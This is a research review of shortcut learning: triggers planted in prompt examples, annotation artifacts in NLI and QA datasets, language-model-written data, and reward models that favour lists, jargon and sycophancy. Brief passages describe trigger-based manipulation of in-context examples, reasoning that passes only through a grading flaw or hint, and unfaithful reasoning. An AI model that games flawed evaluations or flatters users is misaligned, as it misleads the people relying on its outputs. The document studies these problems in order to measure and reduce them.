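In-context learning does not change a model's weights, so it cannot cause forgetting that way, but the examples in a prompt can still introduce a shortcut. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested this with prompts containing four labelled reviews. They added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every review with one of the two labels, so that the trigger predicted the labels as well as the sentiment did. At test time they added the trigger to reviews with the other label, so that a model relying on it would answer wrongly.

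Accuracy fell on nearly every test. With a single common word as the trigger, GPT2-large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In control experiments, accuracy changed by only a few points when the trigger appeared only in the prompt or only in the test reviews, which suggests that the trigger did not simply make the text harder to understand.

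Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such triggers, but their results don't show this consistently. The table shows how many percentage points each OPT model lost. The first two tasks used the trigger sentence. In the third, models had to pick out a film director's name, and the trigger word marked directors in the prompt but an actor in the test question.

| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | Sentiment of product reviews | Director's name |
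|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 21.8 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 27.4 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 23.6 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 33.7 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

The largest model lost the most accuracy on film reviews but the least on the other two tasks. Comparing drops in accuracy can also mislead when a model's accuracy was already low. GPT2-base lost only 0.2 points on film reviews with the trigger word, but it had scored just 50.2% without it.

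The performance loss generally shrank as the prompt grew from two examples to eight, even though the trigger still matched the label every time. But a trigger in one of eight examples caused a larger loss than a trigger in all four examples with the target label. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that models are very good at spotting shortcuts, but it is an odd result if models weigh how often a feature occurs with a label. Choosing the examples that gave the best ordinary accuracy did not remove the problem. A writing style, such as Shakespearean English, also worked as a trigger, which is closer to what might happen by accident in real data.

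### Ordinary examples can also do harm

Examples in a prompt can make a model worse even when nobody has planted a trigger in them. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assembled tests for six shortcuts, including word overlap, negation and writing style. They compared prompts with no examples, prompts with three random MNLI examples, and prompts that asked the model to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy on word-overlap pairs from HANS whose correct answer is not entailment.

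| Model | No examples | Three MNLI examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.2% | 84.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8% | 38.7% | 77.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 40.0% | 75.3% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2% | 48.5% | 74.6% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 40.7% | 3.6% | 69.7% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 41.7% | 0.0% | 32.0% |

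Examples lowered accuracy for six of the eight models. As with fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose on ordinary MNLI, from 56.7% to 61.7%, but fell sharply on these pairs. Within the LLaMA2 family, the examples lowered the largest model's accuracy the most, but it did much better when it reasoned first. But reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 73.5% to 61.3% on a related shortcut, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

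Yuan and colleagues suggest that models acquire biases from the examples. But the examples probably didn't teach the overlap rule directly, because pairs with complete word overlap are so rare in MNLI that three random pairs would seldom include one. It seems more likely that the examples made the models answer "entailment" more often, or brought out biases they had already learned from similar data.

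When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples from the challenge data instead of MNLI, its accuracy on the contradicting overlap pairs rose sharply to 90.3%, which is better than with no examples. But this approach requires someone to know about the shortcut and collect labelled cases of it. It also worked less well on a shortcut involving clauses, where accuracy was 35.0% with challenge examples, 9.3% with MNLI examples and 40.2% with no examples.

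### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same shortcut

Earlier studies had suggested that prompting was more robust than fine-tuning, but some compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models that had about 1/500 as many parameters. Mosbach and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by using the same OPT models and the same number of examples for both. They drew ten sets of 16 examples from MNLI and from RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, and tested the models on the word-overlap part of HANS.

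| Model | Fine-tuning's advantage after RTE examples | Fine-tuning's advantage after MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 12 points | 9 points |
| OPT-13B | 11 points | 8 points |
| OPT-30B | −2 points | 0 points |

Fine-tuning did better than prompting at the two middle sizes, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the methods were about level at 30 billion. Most of the prompted models scored close to 50% on HANS, so fine-tuning's advantage partly reflects how little those models learned from the prompt. Results for both methods varied widely with the choice of examples. With MNLI prompts, even the 30-billion-parameter model did well on HANS in only four of ten runs.

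The comparison also depends on which fine-tuning checkpoint is used. The figures above use the one with the best accuracy on ordinary validation data. Smaller models did much better on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its HANS score instead. This method requires labelled challenge examples, but in a test with OPT-13B, 50 were enough to identify the good checkpoints.

Fine-tuning usually produces a separate model for each task. A prompted model can handle many tasks, but it must process every example in the prompt again with each new question. Prompt length also limits the number of examples, and OPT's prompts could not hold even 32 from RTE.

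### Few-shot image classifiers

A few photographs of an object may all share a background or colour. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) presents FewSTAB, a test that creates this situation from existing datasets. A captioning model describes each image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives as possible spurious features. FewSTAB then picks five classes and pairs each with a different feature. If the training images show blue vases and green bowls, the test images might include a green vase.

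Zheng and colleagues tested ten few-shot methods, all using ResNet-12, a small image network. They measured accuracy on the worst of the five classes in each task and averaged it over 3,000 tasks. With one training image per class, RFS, one of the stronger methods, scored 27.1% on tasks with randomly chosen images and 18.0% on FewSTAB tasks. With five images per class, it scored 55.7% and 36.9%.

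For most methods, the accuracy gap between random and FewSTAB tasks grew with more images, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the extra images showing the spurious pattern more clearly. For RFS, however, accuracy was about a third lower on FewSTAB tasks than on random tasks with either number of images. Accuracy on the FewSTAB tasks still doubled with the extra images.

Some of the drop could come from FewSTAB choosing unusual test images, but the misleading features clearly matter too. The average drop across the ten methods was 5.1 points when the test images only lacked the feature paired with their own class, and 13.3 points when they could also contain a feature paired with another class. The benchmark excluded large vision-language models, so these numbers come from an older kind of classifier.

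### Newer models and longer reasoning

Models released in 2024 and early 2025 do much better on HANS than BERT did, but they still have trouble with PAWS. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) gave five models eight SNLI examples before testing them on HANS, and eight QQP examples before testing them on PAWS.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
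|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 88% | 84% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 73% | 81% | 58% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 81% | 81% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8B) | 60% | 75% | 74% | 49% |

Every model lost at least 11 points between QQP and PAWS. The overlap shortcut is a likely cause, but the total scores do not separate pairs that support the shortcut from pairs that contradict it. Honda and Oka also did not report scores without examples, so their results cannot show whether the examples reduced or increased the drop.

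One method adds a written argument for each possible label to every example and has the model write such arguments before answering. It raised GPT-4o's PAWS accuracy from 65% to 71% but lowered its QQP accuracy from 84% to 79%, and the longer answers cost more to generate. The small DeepSeek model got worse on PAWS.

Researchers still use planted cues to test models. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes experiments on Gemma and Llama models with wrong labels or square symbols in the prompt's examples. The models often answered every example before the test question, so a program that read only the first line scored the answer to an example instead. Llama's result with squares was 0.065 if these lists of answers counted as no answer, and 0.539 if the analysis excluded lists that never reached the test question. Small differences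 in scoring could therefore change how strong a shortcut appears.

A model that writes out its reasoning can also take shortcuts. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) calls reasoning a shortcut if the answer passes the evaluation only when a hint or a grading flaw is present. In small arithmetic experiments, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) found a similar tendency in models trained to compute (a − b) × c in steps. They skipped the subtraction more often when c made the answer easier to guess, as when c is zero.

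Longer reasoning may shift a model towards less useful features. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked reasoning models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When the prompt included no examples, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as its reasoning budget grew, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with larger budgets, while Qwen3-32B improved and several others showed no clear trend.

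Eight or sixteen examples made every model more accurate, and for all but o3-mini they removed the harm from larger budgets. The examples paired real students with their actual grades, so they contained evidence that study hours mattered more than sleep or stress. By contrast, the MNLI samples that damaged RoBERTa-large contained almost no evidence against relying on word overlap.

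## How annotators and their instructions put shortcuts into data

Word overlap correlates with entailment in MNLI partly because of how workers wrote the hypotheses. A worker who needs a sentence that must be true can drop a few words from the premise, and one who needs a sentence that must be false can insert a "not". Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts because they come from how people produced the data, not from the task itself. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found signs of workers dropping words in SNLI, where they wrote three hypotheses for each photo caption. Every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise in 8.8% of entailment pairs, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

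### Classifiers that read only half of each pair

A hypothesis alone should not reveal its label, since "The pets are sitting on a couch" may follow from one premise and contradict another. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, whereas always giving the most common label would score 34.3% and 35.4%. The hypotheses therefore contain clues to their labels, and these clues must be simple, because the classifier, fastText, looks only at which words and short word sequences a text contains.

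Many of these clues are single words. Entailments often contain general terms such as "animal" or "outdoors", neutral hypotheses add details with words such as "tall" or "because", and contradictions contain "nobody", "never" or "no". In SNLI, "sleeping" also signals a contradiction, since it rules out almost anything a person in a photo might be doing. So does "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a clue, because neutral hypotheses tend to be longer than entailments. But no single clue covers much of the data. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, the most frequent appeared in only 7.6% of contradictions.

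Testing a classifier that is given only part of the input is an easy way to check how a dataset was made. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran this check on ten NLI datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Seven of those datasets appear below.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Accuracy from hypothesis alone | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
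| MNLI | Workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements; workers labelled the pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Software generated them; workers labelled the pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences; workers labelled the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SPR | Software filled templates from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| DPR | Software replaced a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

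The classifier that ignored the premise made its largest relative gains over guessing the most common label where workers wrote the hypotheses. It doubled the accuracy of that baseline on SNLI and beat it by more than half on MNLI. But software can leave patterns too. On SPR, the classifier beat the baseline by about a third and also beat the best published result, 80.6%. Some of that may reflect knowledge of the world, since a reader might guess without a premise that an SPR hypothesis such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing" is true. The datasets also differ in their texts, sizes and labels, so the table cannot isolate the effect of having people write the hypotheses.

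### Artifacts in correct labels

An artifact is different from a labelling error. SNLI pairs a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks with the hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of them, and "contradiction" is the right label. The problem lies in how often a word and a label occur together. Poliak and colleagues measure this with the conditional probability of a label l given a word w:

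p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) counted the word "no" 461 times in the hypotheses of a sample of 8,500 MNLI pairs, and 407 of those occurrences (88%) were in contradictions (*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*). Even if all 407 labels are correct, a model trained on these pairs could learn to treat "no" as a sign of contradiction.

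Rechecking the labels would therefore not remove the artifact, and deleting the examples whose labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone may not either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new artifact. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

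Clues in the data do harm only if models use them. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three NLI models trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. These gaps suggest that the models relied on the clues, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. But a model that used only the hypothesis would have done very badly on the hard examples, so these models evidently used the premise as well.

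### Recognising the writer

Annotators have individual habits, and a small number of them often write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined the consequences in MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. OpenBookQA has 5,457 science questions from 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24% of the questions. CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions from 132 writers.

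They first trained BERT with the writer's identifier attached to each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). A model may not need the identifier, because BERT could often recognise prolific writers from the text alone. Its F1 scores for the five most prolific writers were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 on MNLI.

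A model that relies on the habits of the annotators who wrote its training examples should do worse on examples by new annotators. Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by five minor contributors, trained on the rest, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. They repeated this for five such groups per dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random splits for every group. On MNLI, the difference ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5. The CommonsenseQA results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence.

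To check whether new writers ask harder questions, Geva and colleagues took one prolific writer at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples from the test data to the training data, removing other examples to keep the training set the same size. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both question datasets. Difficulty alone would not explain such a large gain from so few examples, although shared topics might explain some of it. On MNLI the change was marginal, perhaps because its 380 writers contributed more evenly to a much larger dataset.

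Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets. This takes little effort and gives a fairer estimate of how a model will do on other people's text, but it leaves the writers' habits in the training data.

### Patterns that start in the instructions

Some of these habits come from the people who design the task. The SNLI guidelines used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example. The sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence described puppies running "to catch a stick". General nouns and mentions of the outdoors became typical of SNLI's entailments, and phrases about purpose became typical of its neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but they had no comparison group that saw a different example.

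In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in the instructions for 14 datasets, mostly for question answering. For each dataset, they identified the dominant pattern in the instruction examples, defined as the most frequent sequence of two or more words after merging close variants. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's instruction examples followed this pattern, as did 60.5% of the examples workers then wrote. Workers sometimes used the pattern more often than the instruction examples did. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36% of the sample questions asked for a name in wording such as "What is the name", compared with 57% of the training questions.

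The 72.7% average depends heavily on one dataset, MC-TACO, which asks about time. Parmar and colleagues counted its five parts separately, and each part had only two or three instruction examples, all with the same pattern. Counting MC-TACO once lowers the average to about 65%. Several of the patterns are also very broad, such as "what" followed by any auxiliary verb, and people would often write those without prompting. Better evidence comes from a comparison on MC-TACO and Quoref, where workers who received no examples used the dominant pattern much less often.

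Questions that begin "How many yards" can harm a model by crowding out other kinds of question, even though the opening does not give away the answer as "no" in a hypothesis does. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions with the dominant pattern, the smaller models had an average F1 score of 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. On DROP, a dataset about numerical reasoning, the scores were 75.7 and 31.8. With the full training sets, the averages were 56.4 and 52.4, and the DROP score was slightly higher on questions without the pattern, so the variety already in these datasets was enough to remove most of the difference. Larger models generally had smaller gaps.

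Parmar and colleagues recommend giving workers more varied examples, for instance by showing each person a different random sample from a growing pool. Adding more examples is not enough by itself, since the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many examples in their instructions.

### Changing what workers write

If the instructions shape the artifacts, different instructions might prevent them. Bowman and colleagues tested this by collecting five training sets of 8,500 NLI examples each from a pool of 19 professional annotators. One set used the MNLI method of writing from scratch, and each of the others changed one part of that method. To measure artifacts, they trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. To measure transfer, meaning how much training on each set helped with other tasks, they fine-tuned RoBERTa and a second pretrained model, XLNet, first on the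 NLI examples and then on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language understanding benchmark.

| What annotators did | Accuracy from hypothesis alone | SuperGLUE average, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE average, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote from scratch about a sentence | 57.9% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Wrote from scratch about a paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
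| Edited a different but similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Wrote sentences true or false of one premise but not of a similar one | 56.9% (two labels) | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| No NLI training | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |

All four changes reduced the artifacts. The last method produced only entailments and contradictions, so guessing would score about 50%, and its result should be compared with the 62.4% from a two-label MNLI sample of the same size. Editing the premise reduced artifacts most and largely removed the link between negation and contradiction. Yet data from the original method transferred best with both pretrained models. Its lead is small for XLNet, and roughly half of its lead for RoBERTa comes from one task, WSC, in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to. The safest conclusion is that none of the changes improved transfer. They did not save time either, since annotators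 took three to four minutes per premise with every method.

### Labelling sentences that nobody wrote to order

Another approach is to have workers label sentence pairs instead of writing them. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, used software to pair similar sentences from news reports or Wikipedia. They also machine-translated Wikipedia sentences from other languages and paired them with matching English sentences. Labelling is quicker than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many examples as with the MNLI method.

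With the new method, the words most associated with contradiction were no longer negations. But word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests, became a much stronger clue. In the news pairs that software had matched, entailed sentences shared 47% of their distinct words and contradictory ones shared 22%. In the pairs that workers had written, the figures were 24% and 18%.

RoBERTa usually did worse with the automatically paired data. Its average accuracy on nine NLI test sets was 56.6% after training on written news examples and 52.8% after training on paired ones. For Wikipedia, written pairs (53.6%) and pairs matched by similarity (53.8%) did about the same, but translated pairs did worse (48.7%). On five SuperGLUE tasks, first training RoBERTa on the automatic pairs lowered its average score by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while written pairs changed it by half a point or less. All the datasets helped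 BERT slightly, by similar amounts.

### Feedback, experts and banned words

Workers might write fewer artifacts if they were taught what to avoid. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, a randomised trial in which four groups of workers wrote multiple-choice questions about a passage, each with four answers. One group received only the basic instructions. The second group also explained the reasoning behind each question. The other two groups went through a tutorial and several rounds of feedback, after which only the best writers continued. Experts judged the work in one of these groups, and fellow workers judged most of it in the other.

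| Group | Accuracy without the question | Gap between people and RoBERTa | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 69.9% | 7.0 points | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 57.9% | 5.5 points | $2.00 |
| Feedback from other workers | 57.7% | 9.7 points | $5.00 |
| Feedback from experts | 52.0% | 13.9 points | $3.76 |

The first column gives RoBERTa's accuracy when it saw the passage and answers but not the question. Guessing would score 25%. The gap between people and RoBERTa is calculated only on questions where all the human checkers agreed. Expert feedback gave the best test questions by both measures. Including the experts' time would raise its cost to about $4.23 per question. Because expert feedback also involved dropping most of the original workers, the trial cannot separate the effect of teaching people from that of selecting good writers.

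The written explanations did not make the questions harder, possibly because workers put little effort into them. About 48 of 100 sampled explanations repeated others almost word for word. The expert group's questions made the hardest test, but training on them gave no clear advantage over training on the other groups' questions. Each set had only about 1,500 examples, which may be too few to show a difference.

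Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, involved linguists during data collection. Three groups of workers wrote NLI examples over five weekly rounds. After each round, linguists looked for words that predicted a label and banned workers in two of the groups from using them with that label. Workers in these two groups could also earn small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no content words with the premise. One of the two groups could talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

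The interventions reduced the bias that RoBERTa could find in the hypotheses alone, and the difference from the ordinary group grew over the rounds (p = 0.049). Hypothesis-only accuracy still remained above chance in every group. The interventions also made the examples harder for a model already trained on MNLI, which scored 87% on the ordinary group's data and 82% and 84% on the other groups' data. Linguists' time and the bonuses raised the cost per example by 31%, or 59% with the chatroom, which brought no measurable benefit.

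Models trained on the linguists' data did no better on new NLI examples from other sources. After the linguists added challenges about word overlap, the models did better on HANS pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, but the improvement was statistically significant only for a version of RoBERTa already trained on MNLI.

### Why cleaner data did not give better models

The choice of tests explains part of this. Parrish and colleagues used a section of MNLI as one of their outside test sets, and workers had written its hypotheses by the usual method. A model that has learned to link negation with contradiction scores higher on such a test, so removing the artifact from the training data can lower the score even if the model reasons better. The benefit appeared on HANS, which breaks the correlation between overlap and entailment. Parrish and colleagues' other outside test set, ANLI, consists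 of examples that workers wrote to fool a model. Scores on it did not improve either, so shared artifacts cannot be the whole explanation.

Low accuracy from the hypothesis alone can also reflect bad labels, because a classifier cannot predict labels that are partly random. In Vania and colleagues' study, workers' individual labels matched the majority label 73% to 74% of the time for automatic pairs and 76% to 79% for written ones. The researchers acknowledge that this lower label quality may explain their low hypothesis-only scores. Bad labels are a less likely explanation for Bowman and colleagues' results. In the three new datasets with three labels, accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell by 10 to 18 points, while accuracy from full pairs fell by only 2 to 7.

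Restricting what people write may also remove something useful. Bowman and colleagues suggest that open-ended requests bring out creativity that helps in training, and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect. Their experiment did not test this directly, though the transfer results are consistent with it. Those results have limits, because SuperGLUE measures general ability across several tasks and was not designed to detect particular shortcuts. Someone who needs a model that handles negation correctly might reasonably prefer the cleaner data, even if models trained on it have a lower SuperGLUE average.

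### Language models as writers

Developers increasingly use language models to write examples, and crowdworkers use them too. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers on one summarisation task had probably used a language model. To see what artifacts such models produce, Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. Each model wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for about a third of SNLI's premises.

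They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on the human data and between 86% and 96% on the models' data. A much simpler classifier that used only the ten most informative words scored over 60% on each of the models' datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

The models repeated themselves far more than people did. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a caption about people doing something else, and about a third of its contradictions contained the word "swimming". The words "There", "Someone" and "catch", which appeared in the prompt's examples, also became strong clues to a label in at least one model's data.

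The models produced some of the same artifacts as human writers, including negation in contradictions and general nouns in entailments. A BERT classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on other human-written ones. The models also reproduced gender stereotypes, such as associating women with baking and shopping. They mentioned race and ethnicity much less often than people had, which probably explains why Proebsting and Poliak found weaker racial and ethnic associations.

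These patterns appeared in data whose labels were mostly correct. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. GPT-4 matched the crowdworkers on label quality but left stronger artifacts. The other models made more errors, mainly in entailments, where Proebsting and Poliak agreed with only 73% of Llama's labels and 70% of Mistral's.

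The size of the effect may depend on the set-up. Each model received one premise at a time and had no access to its earlier outputs, even after it had used the swimming pool thousands of times, whereas the instructions warned workers against reusing sentences. Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt and did not filter the results, and the models date from 2023. They also did not measure how much the artifacts would harm a model trained on full pairs.

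### Answering without the question

Newer evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where a model may be able to pick the right answer without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the answer choices alone. The model scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a science benchmark partly written with language models, where guessing would score 10%. On MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, it scored 51% without the question or the image. The paper suggests that the growing use of language models to write answer choices makes these shortcuts worse.

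Filtering a benchmark does not necessarily remove shortcuts. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, looked better than the original when models were prompted with only the answer choices. But after fine-tuning on the choices alone, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. A check without training can therefore miss clues that a fine-tuned model would find.

High accuracy without the question does not always mean the data are faulty. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that answered from the choices alone. Some relied on superficial clues, such as one choice that differed from the others, and in one example the models stopped succeeding when the researchers fixed the odd choice. But models also inferred the missing question and then answered it, which takes real skill. The paper proposes using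 the written reasoning to tell these cases apart, though it may not always show how a model reached its answer.

This distinction can change the conclusions researchers draw from a benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit that flags shortcuts by a majority vote of three language models that answer without the question. Models scored much higher on questions they could answer from the choices alone, but slightly lower on questions the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts than on the rest. Using a single model instead of the vote showed similar trends but gave noisier results.

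### Language models as labellers

Language models can also label text that people wrote, where the main risk is wrong labels rather than artifacts in the writing. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much these labels depend on the choice of model and prompt. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science research with 18 language models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from the original labels.

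Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models for about half. The most common mistake was missing a real difference. Someone who chose among the tested models and prompts could make a nonexistent effect look statistically significant in 94.4% of cases and reverse the direction of a real effect in 68.3%.

In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, the nature of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variation in risk, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1%. No style of prompt was reliably safer than another, but rewording a prompt could still change enough labels to alter a particular result, especially one near the significance threshold.

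Baumann and colleagues studied statistical conclusions and did not train new models on the labels. The effect of labelling errors on training depends on whether they are random or follow some feature of the text. Random errors make a task harder to learn. But if a labelling model wrongly marks informal writing as hostile more often than formal writing, a model trained on its labels may learn to treat informality as a sign of hostility. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem if the same labelling model had also labelled the test data.

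Human labels offer some protection against false positives. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels. Statistical corrections to the mixtures also reduced false positives but increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

The choice of annotator also matters. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, compared language models with 24 linguistics students on the subjective task of labelling whether sentences in a TED talk expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or assessed a thing. The students did not agree well with one another, while the best model, after fine-tuning, reached an F1 score of 0.77. One experienced researcher produced the reference labels, so the score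 measures how well the model reproduced that person's judgements. As with the prolific writers in OpenBookQA, only labels from other people could show whether the model had learned the task or just that researcher's way of labelling.

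## Shortcuts from preference labels, rubrics and rewards

Much of the human data used to train chat assistants comes from annotators who read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The data records which response they chose but not why, so each choice fits even more possible rules than an ordinary label does. Annotators who only compare responses don't leave their own writing habits in the data, unlike the people who wrote NLI hypotheses. But any feature that the preferred responses tend to share can become a shortcut.

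### From choices to a reward

People cannot judge every response a model produces during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore use annotators' choices to train a reward model that scores each response. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

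P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that real choices also reflect fatigue, task instructions and disagreement about values, which the formula does not capture.

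A small example shows how a modest preference can become a fixed habit. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Suppose a reward model can detect only lists, and gives a response w points if it has one and 0 if it does not. Pairs in which both responses or neither has a list say nothing about w, because their scores are equal whatever its value. On the remaining pairs, the best fit is σ(w) = 0.655, which gives

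w = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64.

This weight describes the annotators accurately. But a policy that maximises the reward will always write lists, because a list adds 0.64 to the reward on every prompt, including those where annotators preferred prose. In the same data, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time, which gives a weight of only 0.18, but a policy that maximised that reward would still use jargon every time.

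Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it was before RLHF. For a penalty of strength β, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

If the reference policy writes a list 30% of the time, the reward in the example raises that share to 45% when β is 1, to 91% when β is 0.2 and to 99.6% when β is 0.1. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, but does not change which response in a pair scores higher. A test of a reward model's rankings therefore cannot show how much a policy will rely on a shortcut.

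Real reward models score the whole response and can weigh a list against the content. The annotators' choices alone also don't show whether they liked the lists themselves or whether the responses with lists were better in other ways.

### Five features and what people think of them

Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, to separate each feature from whatever usually accompanies it. A language model rewrote a response to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people compared the two versions of each of 100 responses. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which a model's preference differs from the human majority's.

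Four reward models trained on the Skywork data had an average miscalibration rate of 39.4%, and the rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. The change of sign seems more important than the difference in strength that Bharadwaj and colleagues emphasise, which is about threefold, because it means the models favoured features that people slightly disliked.

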